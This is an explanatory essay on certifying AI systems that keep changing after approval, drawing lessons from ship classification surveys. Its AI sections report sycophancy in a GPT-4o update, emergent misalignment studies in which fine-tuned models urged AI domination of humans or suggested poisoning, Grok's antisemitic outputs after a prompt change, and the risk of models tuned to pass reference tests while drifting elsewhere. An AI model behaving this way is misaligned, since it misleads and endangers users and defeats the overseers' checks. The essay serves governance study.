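# Certifying AI systems that keep changing after approval: lessons from ship classification

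## What a certificate says, and how AI systems change after it is issued

In certification, an independent body examines something against published requirements and, if it meets them, attests to that in writing. Lifts, electrical goods, aircraft parts and ships are all certified this way. AI systems are harder to certify because their makers keep changing them after release, while the certificate still describes the system that the examiner saw. Shipping has faced a similar problem since the eighteenth century. Hulls rust and owners refit engines, so the societies that certify ships have had to find ways to keep old certificates accurate.

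### Certification and its neighbours

The common vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish jointly. It describes how to assess an object against requirements stated in advance. The object can be a product, a service, a design or a whole organisation. An assessor gathers evidence by sampling, testing or inspecting it. A reviewer considers whether the evidence is good enough, and then someone decides whether the object fulfils the requirements. If it does, the body responsible issues a statement saying so. The standard calls this "certification" if the body is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the object, and "declaration" if the supplier issues the statement.

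A certificate covers a defined range of objects or characteristics, called its scope, and reports compliance that has already been demonstrated. Keeping it valid takes further work, which ISO/IEC call surveillance. The assessor repeats the examination systematically, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the object no longer complies.

A test result is narrower than a certificate. It records some characteristic of the object, such as a model's score on a set of questions about dangerous biology, and somebody still has to decide what score is acceptable. An audit gathers information and judges how far the object meets the requirements, but it can end in a list of shortcomings and no certificate. A licence is permission, normally from a public authority, to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority may require a certificate first. *Six lessons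 for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from CDEI, a UK government centre on data and AI, lists aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices as fields where regulation creates the need for certification, and notes that firms elsewhere may seek it voluntarily to win customers' trust.

A ship's certificate attests only that the ship complies with the classification society's own rules. *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), states that the certificate is not a "warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness". The society cannot offer one because it has no control over how the owner and crew run and maintain the ship between visits. Anyone certifying an AI model that thousands of other companies build into their products would be in much the same position.

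Under these definitions, a system card (the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model) is at most a declaration. It is unsurprising that AI has little certification in the strict sense. CDEI interviewed experts from other sectors in 2023 and found that certification had been one of the last parts of governance to mature, after the standards and assessment methods it depends on.

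### What can change after approval

A certificate for an AI system has to cover more than the model. The model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, only partly determine how the system behaves for a user. The rest depends on the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the tools it can call, such as a search engine, any memory it keeps between sessions, and safeguards such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Together these make up the system's configuration. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that take part in their own improvement, recommends evaluating the complete configuration that users will get, because memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behaviour while the weights stay the same.

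The most obvious change is to the weights. A developer may retrain the model, fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, or compress it to make it cheaper to run. A new version can be better on average and still fail at particular tasks that the old one handled. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that researchers call these cases "negative flips". A better average score can therefore hide a failure that matters to a particular customer.

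Changing a system prompt doesn't require retraining the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

The software around the model changes too. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list filters, document retrieval, access to tools, the amount of computation allowed per answer, and routing, which decides which model handles a request. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026). If Anthropic edited that rule, a different model could answer the same question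 even though no model's weights had changed.

Memory can also change a system, though more slowly. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models with fixed weights an external memory that turned the outcome of each task into written rules for later use. For both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, success rates started level with and without the memory, then rose with it as it filled and stayed flat without it. The researchers work for a company that develops such memory, but the mechanism is plausible. It can also cause harm. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that poisoned summaries and memories can spread errors from session to session, and that repeated updates to this stored material can change what a model refuses to do after it has passed its safety evaluation.

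Customers also change AI models. Google lets businesses tune its Gemini models by adding a small set of trainable weights to the frozen originals, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. Google's own evaluators may never have seen the tuned model.

Sometimes a system's configuration stays the same but the world around it changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, lists new users, new tasks, newly discovered hazards and wider areas of operation among the events that can make a claim about a deployed system lapse. The same applies to software. A clinic may start using an office writing assistant to sort patients by urgency, or somebody may publish a jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's safeguards), making the model less safe.

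Control over these changes is scattered, and what outsiders can see of them is patchy.

| Change | Who controls it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; a hosting company may also compress them | A new version name, if the developer gives one; statistical traces in the output |
| System prompt | The developer for its own chatbot; a customer for a product built on the model | Usually nothing directly |
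| Tools, filters and routing | The developer, and customers for the tools they add | Some release notes; seldom the route a request took |
| Memory | The developer or customer sets the rules; use fills the store | Little, since the contents are mostly private |
| Customer's fine-tuning | The customer, within limits the developer sets | Usually nothing |
| Environment | Nobody in particular | Often more than the developer can |

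Abraham and Bucknall examined what outsiders can verify about models from nine developers that sell access through an API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. All nine give their models versioned names, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but outsiders could not trace a response from any of the nine APIs to the evaluation of the exact model that produced it. An unchanged name is poor evidence that the model is unchanged, since DeepSeek used "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. A single rater scored the developers from public information, and a co-author checked the evidence, so the result doesn't show what records the companies keep internally. The gap is technically avoidable, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed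 from its files, which lets an evaluator confirm later that the files are identical.

Outsiders can also look for changes statistically. A language model gives every possible next word-fragment a probability, and some APIs report the highest of these. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and watched for shifts in the average reported values. They found 37 likely changes. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, against $146 and $332 for the two older methods they compared it with. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return the probabilities. The test also cannot distinguish retrained weights from a new system prompt or a change of hardware, and a certifier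 would learn little from it about whether a change mattered.

### Versions and continual learning

Today's frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, change mainly in discrete versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The evaluation depends on the freeze because users are meant to get the same weights that the evaluators tested, until the developer releases the next version and somebody evaluates again.

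A system that learns continually has no such step, because its weights change while people are using it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to give way more readily. The report on its refusals is then out of date, although nobody attacked the system or decided to release a new version, and there was no obvious point at which to have it examined again.

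The leading models do not yet work this way. *Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026), which is about making large language models less static, still describes them as largely static after their initial deployment. The notes in *Continual Learning in Token Space* point to one notable commercial exception, the code editor Cursor, whose developers train its code-completion model online from live use. That product is much narrower than a general-purpose assistant.

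The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory from continual learning because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This difference is a good reason to repair them differently. It matters less for whether a certificate is still valid, because a model with a year of accumulated memory may behave differently from the one the examiner tested, even if its weights haven't changed.

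Separate versions can also come out in quick succession. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, going by the dates of news reports that Last Week in AI collected.

### Four responses to change

The simplest response is to freeze the approved version. An inspector who has calibrated an electricity meter puts a seal on it, and breaking the seal ends the approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains why a developer might want to do the same with a model. After release, a model file accumulates benchmark results, integration tests, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. According to the paper, the main drawback of letting a deployed model learn is losing that certification, more than the computing time. But freezing a model also preserves its faults, and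 the developer cannot train away a newly discovered jailbreak without ending the approval. Freezing the weights also does not stop the system's prompts, tools and memory from changing.

Another approach is to re-examine on a schedule, as with a car's annual roadworthiness test. The garage tests the car whether or not the owner reports a change, which helps when changes are hard to see. The weakness is the time between tests. Brakes can fail the week after a test, and a yearly examination of a model on OpenAI's September timetable would reach most versions long after customers had switched to newer ones.

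Re-examination can instead follow a trigger, meaning an event such as an update or an incident. For AI, Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers with different requirements. A marked shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in general behaviour would require updated documentation, and a changed component, such as a system prompt or filter, would require a logged disclosure. It is hard to decide which changes are material, meaning large enough that the earlier evidence may no longer hold. EU law has its own tests for this. Developers can also misjudge it, as OpenAI did with an update to its model GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. Abraham and Bucknall concede that if the thresholds are numerical, a company may tune its model to the reference tests while the model drifts on everything else.

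The remaining response is to approve the process for making changes. A food inspector, for example, checks how a restaurant stores and cooks its ingredients but lets the chef change the menu. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify modifications in advance. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) turns the idea into a statistical check for language models. The developer first declares the region of inputs in which an update may alter the model's decisions. The new model then runs alongside the old one on real traffic, and every decision that changes outside the declared region counts as leakage. Because the check only compares the two models, it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, but it also cannot show that the intended change was a good one. Most of the experiments used multiple-choice and classification questions (34,136 of them),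 where a changed decision is easy to recognise. It is much harder to say what counts as a changed decision in a long conversation or a day of autonomous work.

### Ship classification

Ship classification has long combined several of these responses. In 1760 marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess the ships that owners brought to them for cover. Their earliest surviving register, for 1764 to 1766, comes from an attempt to grade every ship's condition each year, with one letter for the hull and another for the equipment. Numbers later replaced the equipment letters, giving rise to the grade "A1". The committee's modern successors are classification societies, non-governmental bodies that publish technical rules for ships, check ships against them and keep a register of those that comply. A ship is now either in class or out of it. The twelve members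 of the societies' international association, IACS, class more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, according to REMPEC's *International Association of Classification Societies (IACS)*. A society reviews the design, watches the construction, and then sends surveyors back on a five-year cycle of examinations. Between visits, IACS explains, the owner must promptly report any damage or defect that may affect the ship's class. If a surveyor finds such a defect, the society can impose a condition of class, which requires a repair, measure or further survey by a deadline. An owner who does not comply risks having the ship's class suspended.

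## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A shipowner can only report damage that someone has noticed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release, and most of the results looked good.

OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Outsiders cannot check most of this account, though some details are credible because they embarrass the company.

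### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

OpenAI routinely updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and counted five major updates in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. To prepare an update, staff often test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it.

GPT-4o's training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer,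 so the thumbs data probably made the problem worse.

According to OpenAI, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

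Before the release, OpenAI had run the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality, and the scores were generally good. Its safety evaluations, which can block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause direct harm. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get better ratings.

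Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch. With this update, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but some disliked the change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Within a week, it had run three different configurations under the name GPT-4o.

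OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. The company also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for some updates, and announcements that explain an update's known limitations. These commitments are voluntary, and OpenAI made no provision for outsiders to check them.

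### What a certificate would have been worth

If an independent body had certified GPT-4o at the start of April 2025, its certificate would have been of very little use to a ChatGPT user on 25 April. The certificate would still have been accurate about the model the body examined, but ChatGPT no longer ran that model. The certifier might not have known about the change, since OpenAI did not proactively announce the update and later conceded that it had put too little about it in the release notes. By 29 April OpenAI had restored the old model, and the certificate would have applied to ChatGPT again.

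Examining the new version might not have helped. If the certifier had applied only the standards of OpenAI's own release tests, the sycophantic model would have passed and received its own certificate.

A rule that identified material changes by scores on existing tests would have missed the update, because the scores were fine. A rule that let the developer decide would also have missed it, because OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle". Abraham and Bucknall's triggers would probably have required only new documentation, since sycophancy is not a shift in capabilities or refusals.

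A rule that counted any retraining as a material change would have required re-examination of the April update. At about five major updates a year, re-examining each one seems affordable for a company of OpenAI's size, though the examiner would still have needed a test for sycophancy or enough time to notice it in conversation. A narrower rule could cover only changes to the reward signals. Its close fit to this case is a reason for suspicion, because rules designed around a known accident tend to fit that accident well. It would also apply often, because OpenAI is always experimenting with new signals.

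The best warning came from the testers. A rule that delayed the release until somebody had investigated any unresolved objection from an expert tester could have worked here without anyone having to predict sycophancy. OpenAI's new policy comes close to this, but OpenAI still decides what counts as resolved.

### Small changes with large effects

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Experiments on this effect suggest that a rule based on the size of a change, such as the amount of new training data, would work badly, though a regulator might prefer one because size is easy to measure.

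Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. This was very little data compared with the original training. When they asked the model about other things, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The unmodified GPT-4o almost never did.

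Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, described the control experiments in a 2025 talk called *Emergent Misalignment*. The misaligned answers disappeared when the researchers used secure code instead, and almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code and gave a reason. So the model could learn to write the same sort of flawed code and still behave normally elsewhere if the users in the examples had asked for it. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, including, according to Quanta Magazine, one for a napalm recipe, so a certifier who only repeated a refusal test could easily have passed it.

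Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 pieces of advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Incorrect advice caused broad misalignment in every subject, while correct advice did not. They also mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but code required 75% bad examples. Even a rule limiting the share of bad data would therefore need a different limit for each subject.

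A small change can also reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. It is unclear how general this is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, but the recovery largely disappeared once they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones.

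Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They noted that Betley's team had picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the answers, because they showed interesting behaviour. They also found that misalignment tended to arrive late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and was not yet significantly misaligned. A developer who stopped there would have avoided most of the problem. (Evans, by contrast, reported a gap between the secure-code and insecure-code models from very early in training.)

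Within that run, more training meant more misalignment, but across models and datasets, the same amount of training could cause a lot of misalignment or none. The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

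Predicting an update's effects from its training data is also unreliable. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could predict if fine-tuning on a given dataset would increase failures such as deception or sycophancy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did no better than chance. A forecaster that the researchers built for the task was about 70% accurate on a test in which fine-tuning increased failures in half the cases. This could help an examiner decide what to test first, but it would miss too many harmful changes to replace testing. The researchers also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough proxy for behaviour in conversation.

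Testing a model after a change can be misleading if it relies on one overall score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. A rule based only on the total could therefore miss an update that made a model less abusive but more deceptive.

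### Grok's prompt in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong without any retraining. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot accidentally restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off.

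xAI's full statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, lists eleven short instructions. After experimenting with them, xAI blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Together they led Grok to echo extremist views that users had already expressed.

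According to xAI, the underlying model did not cause the fault, and other services that used it kept working normally. A certificate for the model's weights would have stayed accurate throughout but would not have helped anyone reading Grok's replies. xAI also said that it normally tested a new model by itself and then tested the whole chatbot, including the system prompt. It did not explain how the old instructions got past these tests. Afterwards it added more pre-release checks, which suggests that a change to the upstream code had received less scrutiny than a new model.

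xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts, so outsiders might have hoped to spot the change themselves. But the programmer Simon Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. Willison recommended that xAI make the public record update automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. A certifier would want the same arrangement, because a record that staff update by hand can differ from what is running.

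### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of changes in ChatGPT, shows how easy they are to misread. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to identify which of 1,000 numbers were prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

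The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study mistook a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. The study's own figures support this objection. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which gives a score of about 50% on this test regardless of the model's ability. It had also stopped reasoning step by step when prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March version scored only 59.6% when it wasn't asked to reason step by step, so much of its apparent advantage came from writing out its working.

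The distinction made little difference to a customer whose product used those answers, since they were wrong either way. It matters more to a certifier testing for dangerous abilities. If a model scores worse on questions about biological weapons after an update, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped writing out its reasoning. In the second case, a differently worded prompt could bring the ability back.

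## The five-year survey cycle of a classed ship

A classification society sends a surveyor aboard a ship every year, even if the owner reports nothing, and every five years it examines the ship thoroughly before issuing a new certificate. If the owner converts the ship without calling in a surveyor, the ship can lose its class. By contrast, in April 2025 OpenAI could replace GPT-4o without telling any outside examiner.

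Ship classification began as a service for the insurers at Lloyd's coffee house and later separated from insurance. According to IACS, Lloyd's Register became a society in its own right in 1834, and rules for building and surveying ships came out the same year.

The *Linnet*, an invented general cargo ship, illustrates how the modern system works. Its owner ordered it in March 2024 and received it in April 2026. Its class certificate runs from 15 April 2026 to 15 April 2031.

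### From drawings to a certificate

The society first checks the plans for the *Linnet* against its rules. Its surveyors then visit the shipyard to check that the builder is following the approved plans, and they visit the factories that make key parts such as the steel, engine and generators. Before delivery, they attend the sea trials, in which the builder tests the ship and its equipment under way. If everything complies and the builder or owner asks for a certificate, the society assigns class.

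The certificate carries a string of codes called class notations. The main symbol shows that the ship's construction complies with the rules, and a construction mark shows how the society surveyed the ship during building. A service notation gives the type of ship. Some societies add a navigation notation that restricts the ship to certain waters, such as coastal or sheltered waters, and such a ship may have a lighter structure. Owners can also apply for notations that go beyond the basic standard or cover special equipment. For example, Bureau Veritas' *Main Changes NR467 Rules for the Classification of Steel Ships* (2026) introduces a notation for ships that burn ethanol.

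Because the notations tie class to a particular use, a change of use can matter even if the ship itself stays the same. Under its *Rules for the Classification of Ships* (2026), the Croatian Register of Shipping (CRS) decides case by case how far to apply its rules afresh when an owner changes the ship's purpose, its navigation area or the number of passengers it may carry. A clinic would be making a similar change if it started using an office writing assistant to sort patients.

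The rules also change. Bureau Veritas reissues its rules for steel ships every six months, so about ten more editions will appear before the *Linnet*'s certificate expires. The owner does not have to rebuild the ship each time. At CRS, a new ship has to meet the rules in force on the date of its building contract, which for the *Linnet* would be March 2024. Later rules apply to a major conversion, or to the altered part if the owner changes only part of the ship. However, existing ships must meet new requirements for keeping class as soon as they take effect. This arrangement saves owners a lot of money, but it means that two ships can both be in class while meeting construction rules written decades apart.

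Bureau Veritas' *Rules for the Classification of Naval Ships* (2025) describes class as the society's "discretionary opinion" that a ship complies with the rules for its declared conditions of use. Class is not a warranty that the ship is seaworthy, and CRS adds that its certification doesn't guarantee the ship's value for sale, insurance or chartering. Classification also generally excludes several things that affect safety, including the number and qualifications of the crew and the ship's life-saving appliances. The *Linnet* could sail in class with too few people on the bridge, and some well-known ships have been lost while in class.

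### The surveys from 2026 to 2031

The anniversary date, 15 April, fixes the *Linnet*'s timetable for the next five years.

| Survey | When it is due | What the surveyor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | 16 January to 15 July each year | General condition of the hull, machinery and equipment, with some tests |
| Intermediate | 16 January 2028 to 15 July 2029 | More of the structure, sometimes with thickness measurements or a dry-docking |
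| Bottom (docking) | Twice in the five years, at most 36 months apart | The outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
| Boiler | Twice in the five years, normally every two and a half years | The drained boiler, inside and out |
| Tailshaft | At intervals that depend on the shaft's design | The shaft that turns the propeller, and its bearing |
| Special (renewal) | Complete by 15 April 2031 | The structure, main machinery and essential systems, in depth |

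The annual window extends three months either side of the anniversary, which lets the owner fit the survey around the ship's voyages. "Annual" surveys can therefore be nearly eighteen months apart. For example, the owner could have the 2027 survey done on 16 January and the 2028 survey on 15 July.

The intermediate window is longer still, from three months before the second anniversary to three months after the third. A sensible owner would combine surveys. If the *Linnet* went into dry dock in May 2028, the surveyor could do the second annual survey, the intermediate survey and the first bottom survey in one visit. The second bottom survey must coincide with the special survey, and a docking in March 2031 would fall within the 36-month limit.

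The owner must finish the special survey by the fifth anniversary, with no three-month margin after that date, but may start it at the fourth annual survey, in 2030, and spread the work over the following months. In total it can take several weeks, depending on the ship's age, size, type and condition. An annual survey takes between several hours and a few days.

Surveyors don't examine every weld, even in a survey that takes several weeks. IACS describes a survey as a visual examination in which the surveyor looks over all the items that the rules list, checks selected parts in detail and witnesses tests. Where the rules require it, ultrasonic equipment measures the remaining thickness of the steel. Surveyors look hardest at the places where experience has shown that ships corrode, crack or carry the most stress, rather than checking a fixed percentage of the ship. They can examine more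 if they doubt the ship's condition.

The required sample grows as the ship ages because steel corrodes and repeated loading causes fatigue. IACS's *Hull Classification Surveys* (2018) sets minimum requirements, including a table of the thickness measurements needed at special surveys. For naval supply ships and similar vessels, Bureau Veritas has separate intermediate hull surveys for ships aged 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and over 15 years. Ships in the enhanced survey programme, a stricter regime for types such as oil tankers and bulk carriers, must go into dry dock for the intermediate bottom survey once they are 15 years old. Divers may be able to inspect a younger ship afloat.

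The *Linnet*'s special survey in 2031 will therefore be its lightest. If the ship is still trading in 2046, its owner should expect to pay for a much longer one.

### A crack beside a cargo hatch

Suppose a surveyor boards the *Linnet* in May 2027 for its first annual survey and finds a short crack in the deck steel beside a cargo hatch.

What happens next depends on how serious the crack is. If it accompanied corrosion beyond the allowed limits and threatened the ship's strength or watertightness, the owner would have to repair it promptly and thoroughly. The society wouldn't let the ship carry on trading with a promise to fix it later. In this case the surrounding steel is sound, and the surveyor accepts a temporary repair for a limited period. The society imposes a condition of class requiring a permanent repair by 31 August 2027. (Until July 2020, some societies called this a "recommendation",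 which made it sound optional.)

The owner might take the *Linnet* to a repair yard in July, where a surveyor checks the work and clears the condition. The ship remains in class throughout.

If the yard has no space until October, the owner can ask the society to postpone the deadline, as long as they agree before 31 August. The society may want to look at the temporary repair again first. If it sets a new date of 31 October, the ship stays in class with the condition still on its record.

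If the owner misses the deadline, the society starts its suspension procedure, but someone at the society must decide whether to suspend. Suppose it suspends the *Linnet*'s class on 10 September and the yard completes the repair on 1 November. The society reinstates the class once a surveyor has verified the work, but it does not backdate the reinstatement, so under IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019), the ship was out of class for those seven and a half weeks. If the ship kept trading without the repair, the society would have to withdraw its class after six months, on 10 March 2028.

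A condition of class lets a society deal with faults, such as small cracks, that are too serious to ignore but not serious enough to stop the ship. The risk is that the society will keep postponing the repair.

Surveyors record lesser matters as memoranda. They might write one for a slight dent that does not weaken the hull. However, IACS notes that some memoranda require recurring surveys or new equipment, and that these have the same effect as conditions of class. A buyer who checked only the *Linnet*'s list of conditions might miss them.

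### Damage and alterations between surveys

The surveyor found this crack at a scheduled visit, but most damage happens when no surveyor is aboard. If the *Linnet* hits a quay in November, the owner must tell the society without delay. The society then sends a surveyor as soon as possible to decide whether the ship still complies. The surveyor examines the ship again after the repair.

Planned work also requires a surveyor if it affects class. An owner who wants to lengthen the ship, cut a new opening in the deck or replace damaged frames has to call the society first. Changes to some of the ship's software can trigger a survey too. The society may also survey the ship when it gets a new owner, name or flag, mainly to update its documents.

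All this depends on the owner's honesty. IACS asks owners to notify the society "if there is the least question" about whether damage affects class, but an owner who does so may have to pay for repairs and lose weeks of trade. The annual survey provides some protection, because a surveyor may notice a fresh weld or a patch of new paint. It would be less likely to reveal damage inside a tank that the surveyor has no reason to enter that year.

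The society can impose a severe penalty, suspension of class, but only for violations it learns about. It can suspend class if the owner finds damage and doesn't request a survey, or carries out repairs or alterations without a surveyor. It can also do so if the ship breaks the rules in operation, for example by sailing so heavily loaded that it sits lower in the water than its assigned limit.

### Suspension and withdrawal

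A missed periodic survey is much easier to detect than hidden damage, and the consequences are stricter. If the *Linnet*'s annual survey is still incomplete after 15 July, its class is automatically suspended. The same applies to the intermediate survey after 15 July 2029 and to the special survey after 15 April 2031. The only general exception is for a ship with a surveyor already attending to complete the work.

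An owner who cannot finish the special survey in time may get up to three more months, but only in what IACS calls exceptional circumstances. These are a lack of dry docks, repair facilities, materials or spare parts, or delays caused by avoiding severe weather. A surveyor must first board the ship, carry out an annual survey, re-examine any conditions of class and complete as much of the special survey as practicable. If the ship is due for dry-docking during the extension, divers usually have to examine the hull as well. The owner gets the extension only if the surveyor then recommends it.

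Finishing a special survey late does not push back the due date of the next one. If the *Linnet* finished its special survey in July 2031, the next five-year period would still start from 15 April 2031. Without this rule, an owner could extend every five-year cycle by three months and avoid one special survey over the life of a very old ship.

If the certificate expires while the *Linnet* is at sea, the society can also extend it until the next port, provided it agreed beforehand and has arranged for a surveyor to meet the ship. If a war, a strike or a travel ban stops the survey, the society may let the ship sail in class to unload and then to a port where a surveyor can finish the survey. If the owner lays up the ship (takes it out of service) before a survey is due, the society doesn't have to suspend it. If the ship was already suspended, it stays suspended until a surveyor completes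 the overdue work.

A late survey has the scope that applied on its original due date, even if the ship has since moved into an older age group. *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (IACS, 2025) reports that IACS's survey panel settled this in 2013, when it considered a ship that began its second special survey two days after turning ten. Based on its age, the ship would have needed the more extensive measurements required at the third survey. IACS decided that the second survey was enough. This is fair for a two-day delay, but a ship surveyed several months late also gets the lighter examination.

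The current version of the suspension procedure took effect on 1 January 2026. It clarifies which societies the procedure covers and does not change the deadlines. The procedure applies to most seagoing vessels of more than 100 gross tons, but a society may use its own procedure for some types, such as fishing vessels and drilling units.

Survey deadlines work only if someone tracks them. According to IACS's overview, a society may not know that there are grounds to suspend a ship's class, because staff record survey dates but do not systematically monitor them. While it is unaware, the society generally cannot confirm that the ship is in class. Software has probably made this less of a problem. For instance, the online system described in DNV's *Main class hull surveys* can calculate at any time which parts of a ship's hull still need examining.

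A society also withdraws class if the owner asks it to, if the ship is lost, or if the owner declares that the ship will not trade again. If a ship bound for the scrapyard has an overdue survey, the society may hold off suspending its class and issue a short-term certificate for one direct voyage without cargo, as long as a surveyor finds the ship fit to go.

### Flag states, insurers and port inspectors

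When the society suspends the *Linnet*'s class, it writes to the owner and to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. It also publishes the suspension on its website and reports it to Equasis, a public database of ships. It notifies insurers directly if they have asked.

The letter to the flag state matters because a ship needs more than class to trade. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state must take the measures necessary to keep its ships safe. Most of the detailed requirements come from treaties agreed at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The best known is SOLAS, the convention on the safety of life at sea. Ships carry statutory certificates showing that they comply with these treaties. The certificates cover areas such as fire protection, pollution control and life-saving equipment, some of which classification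 leaves out.

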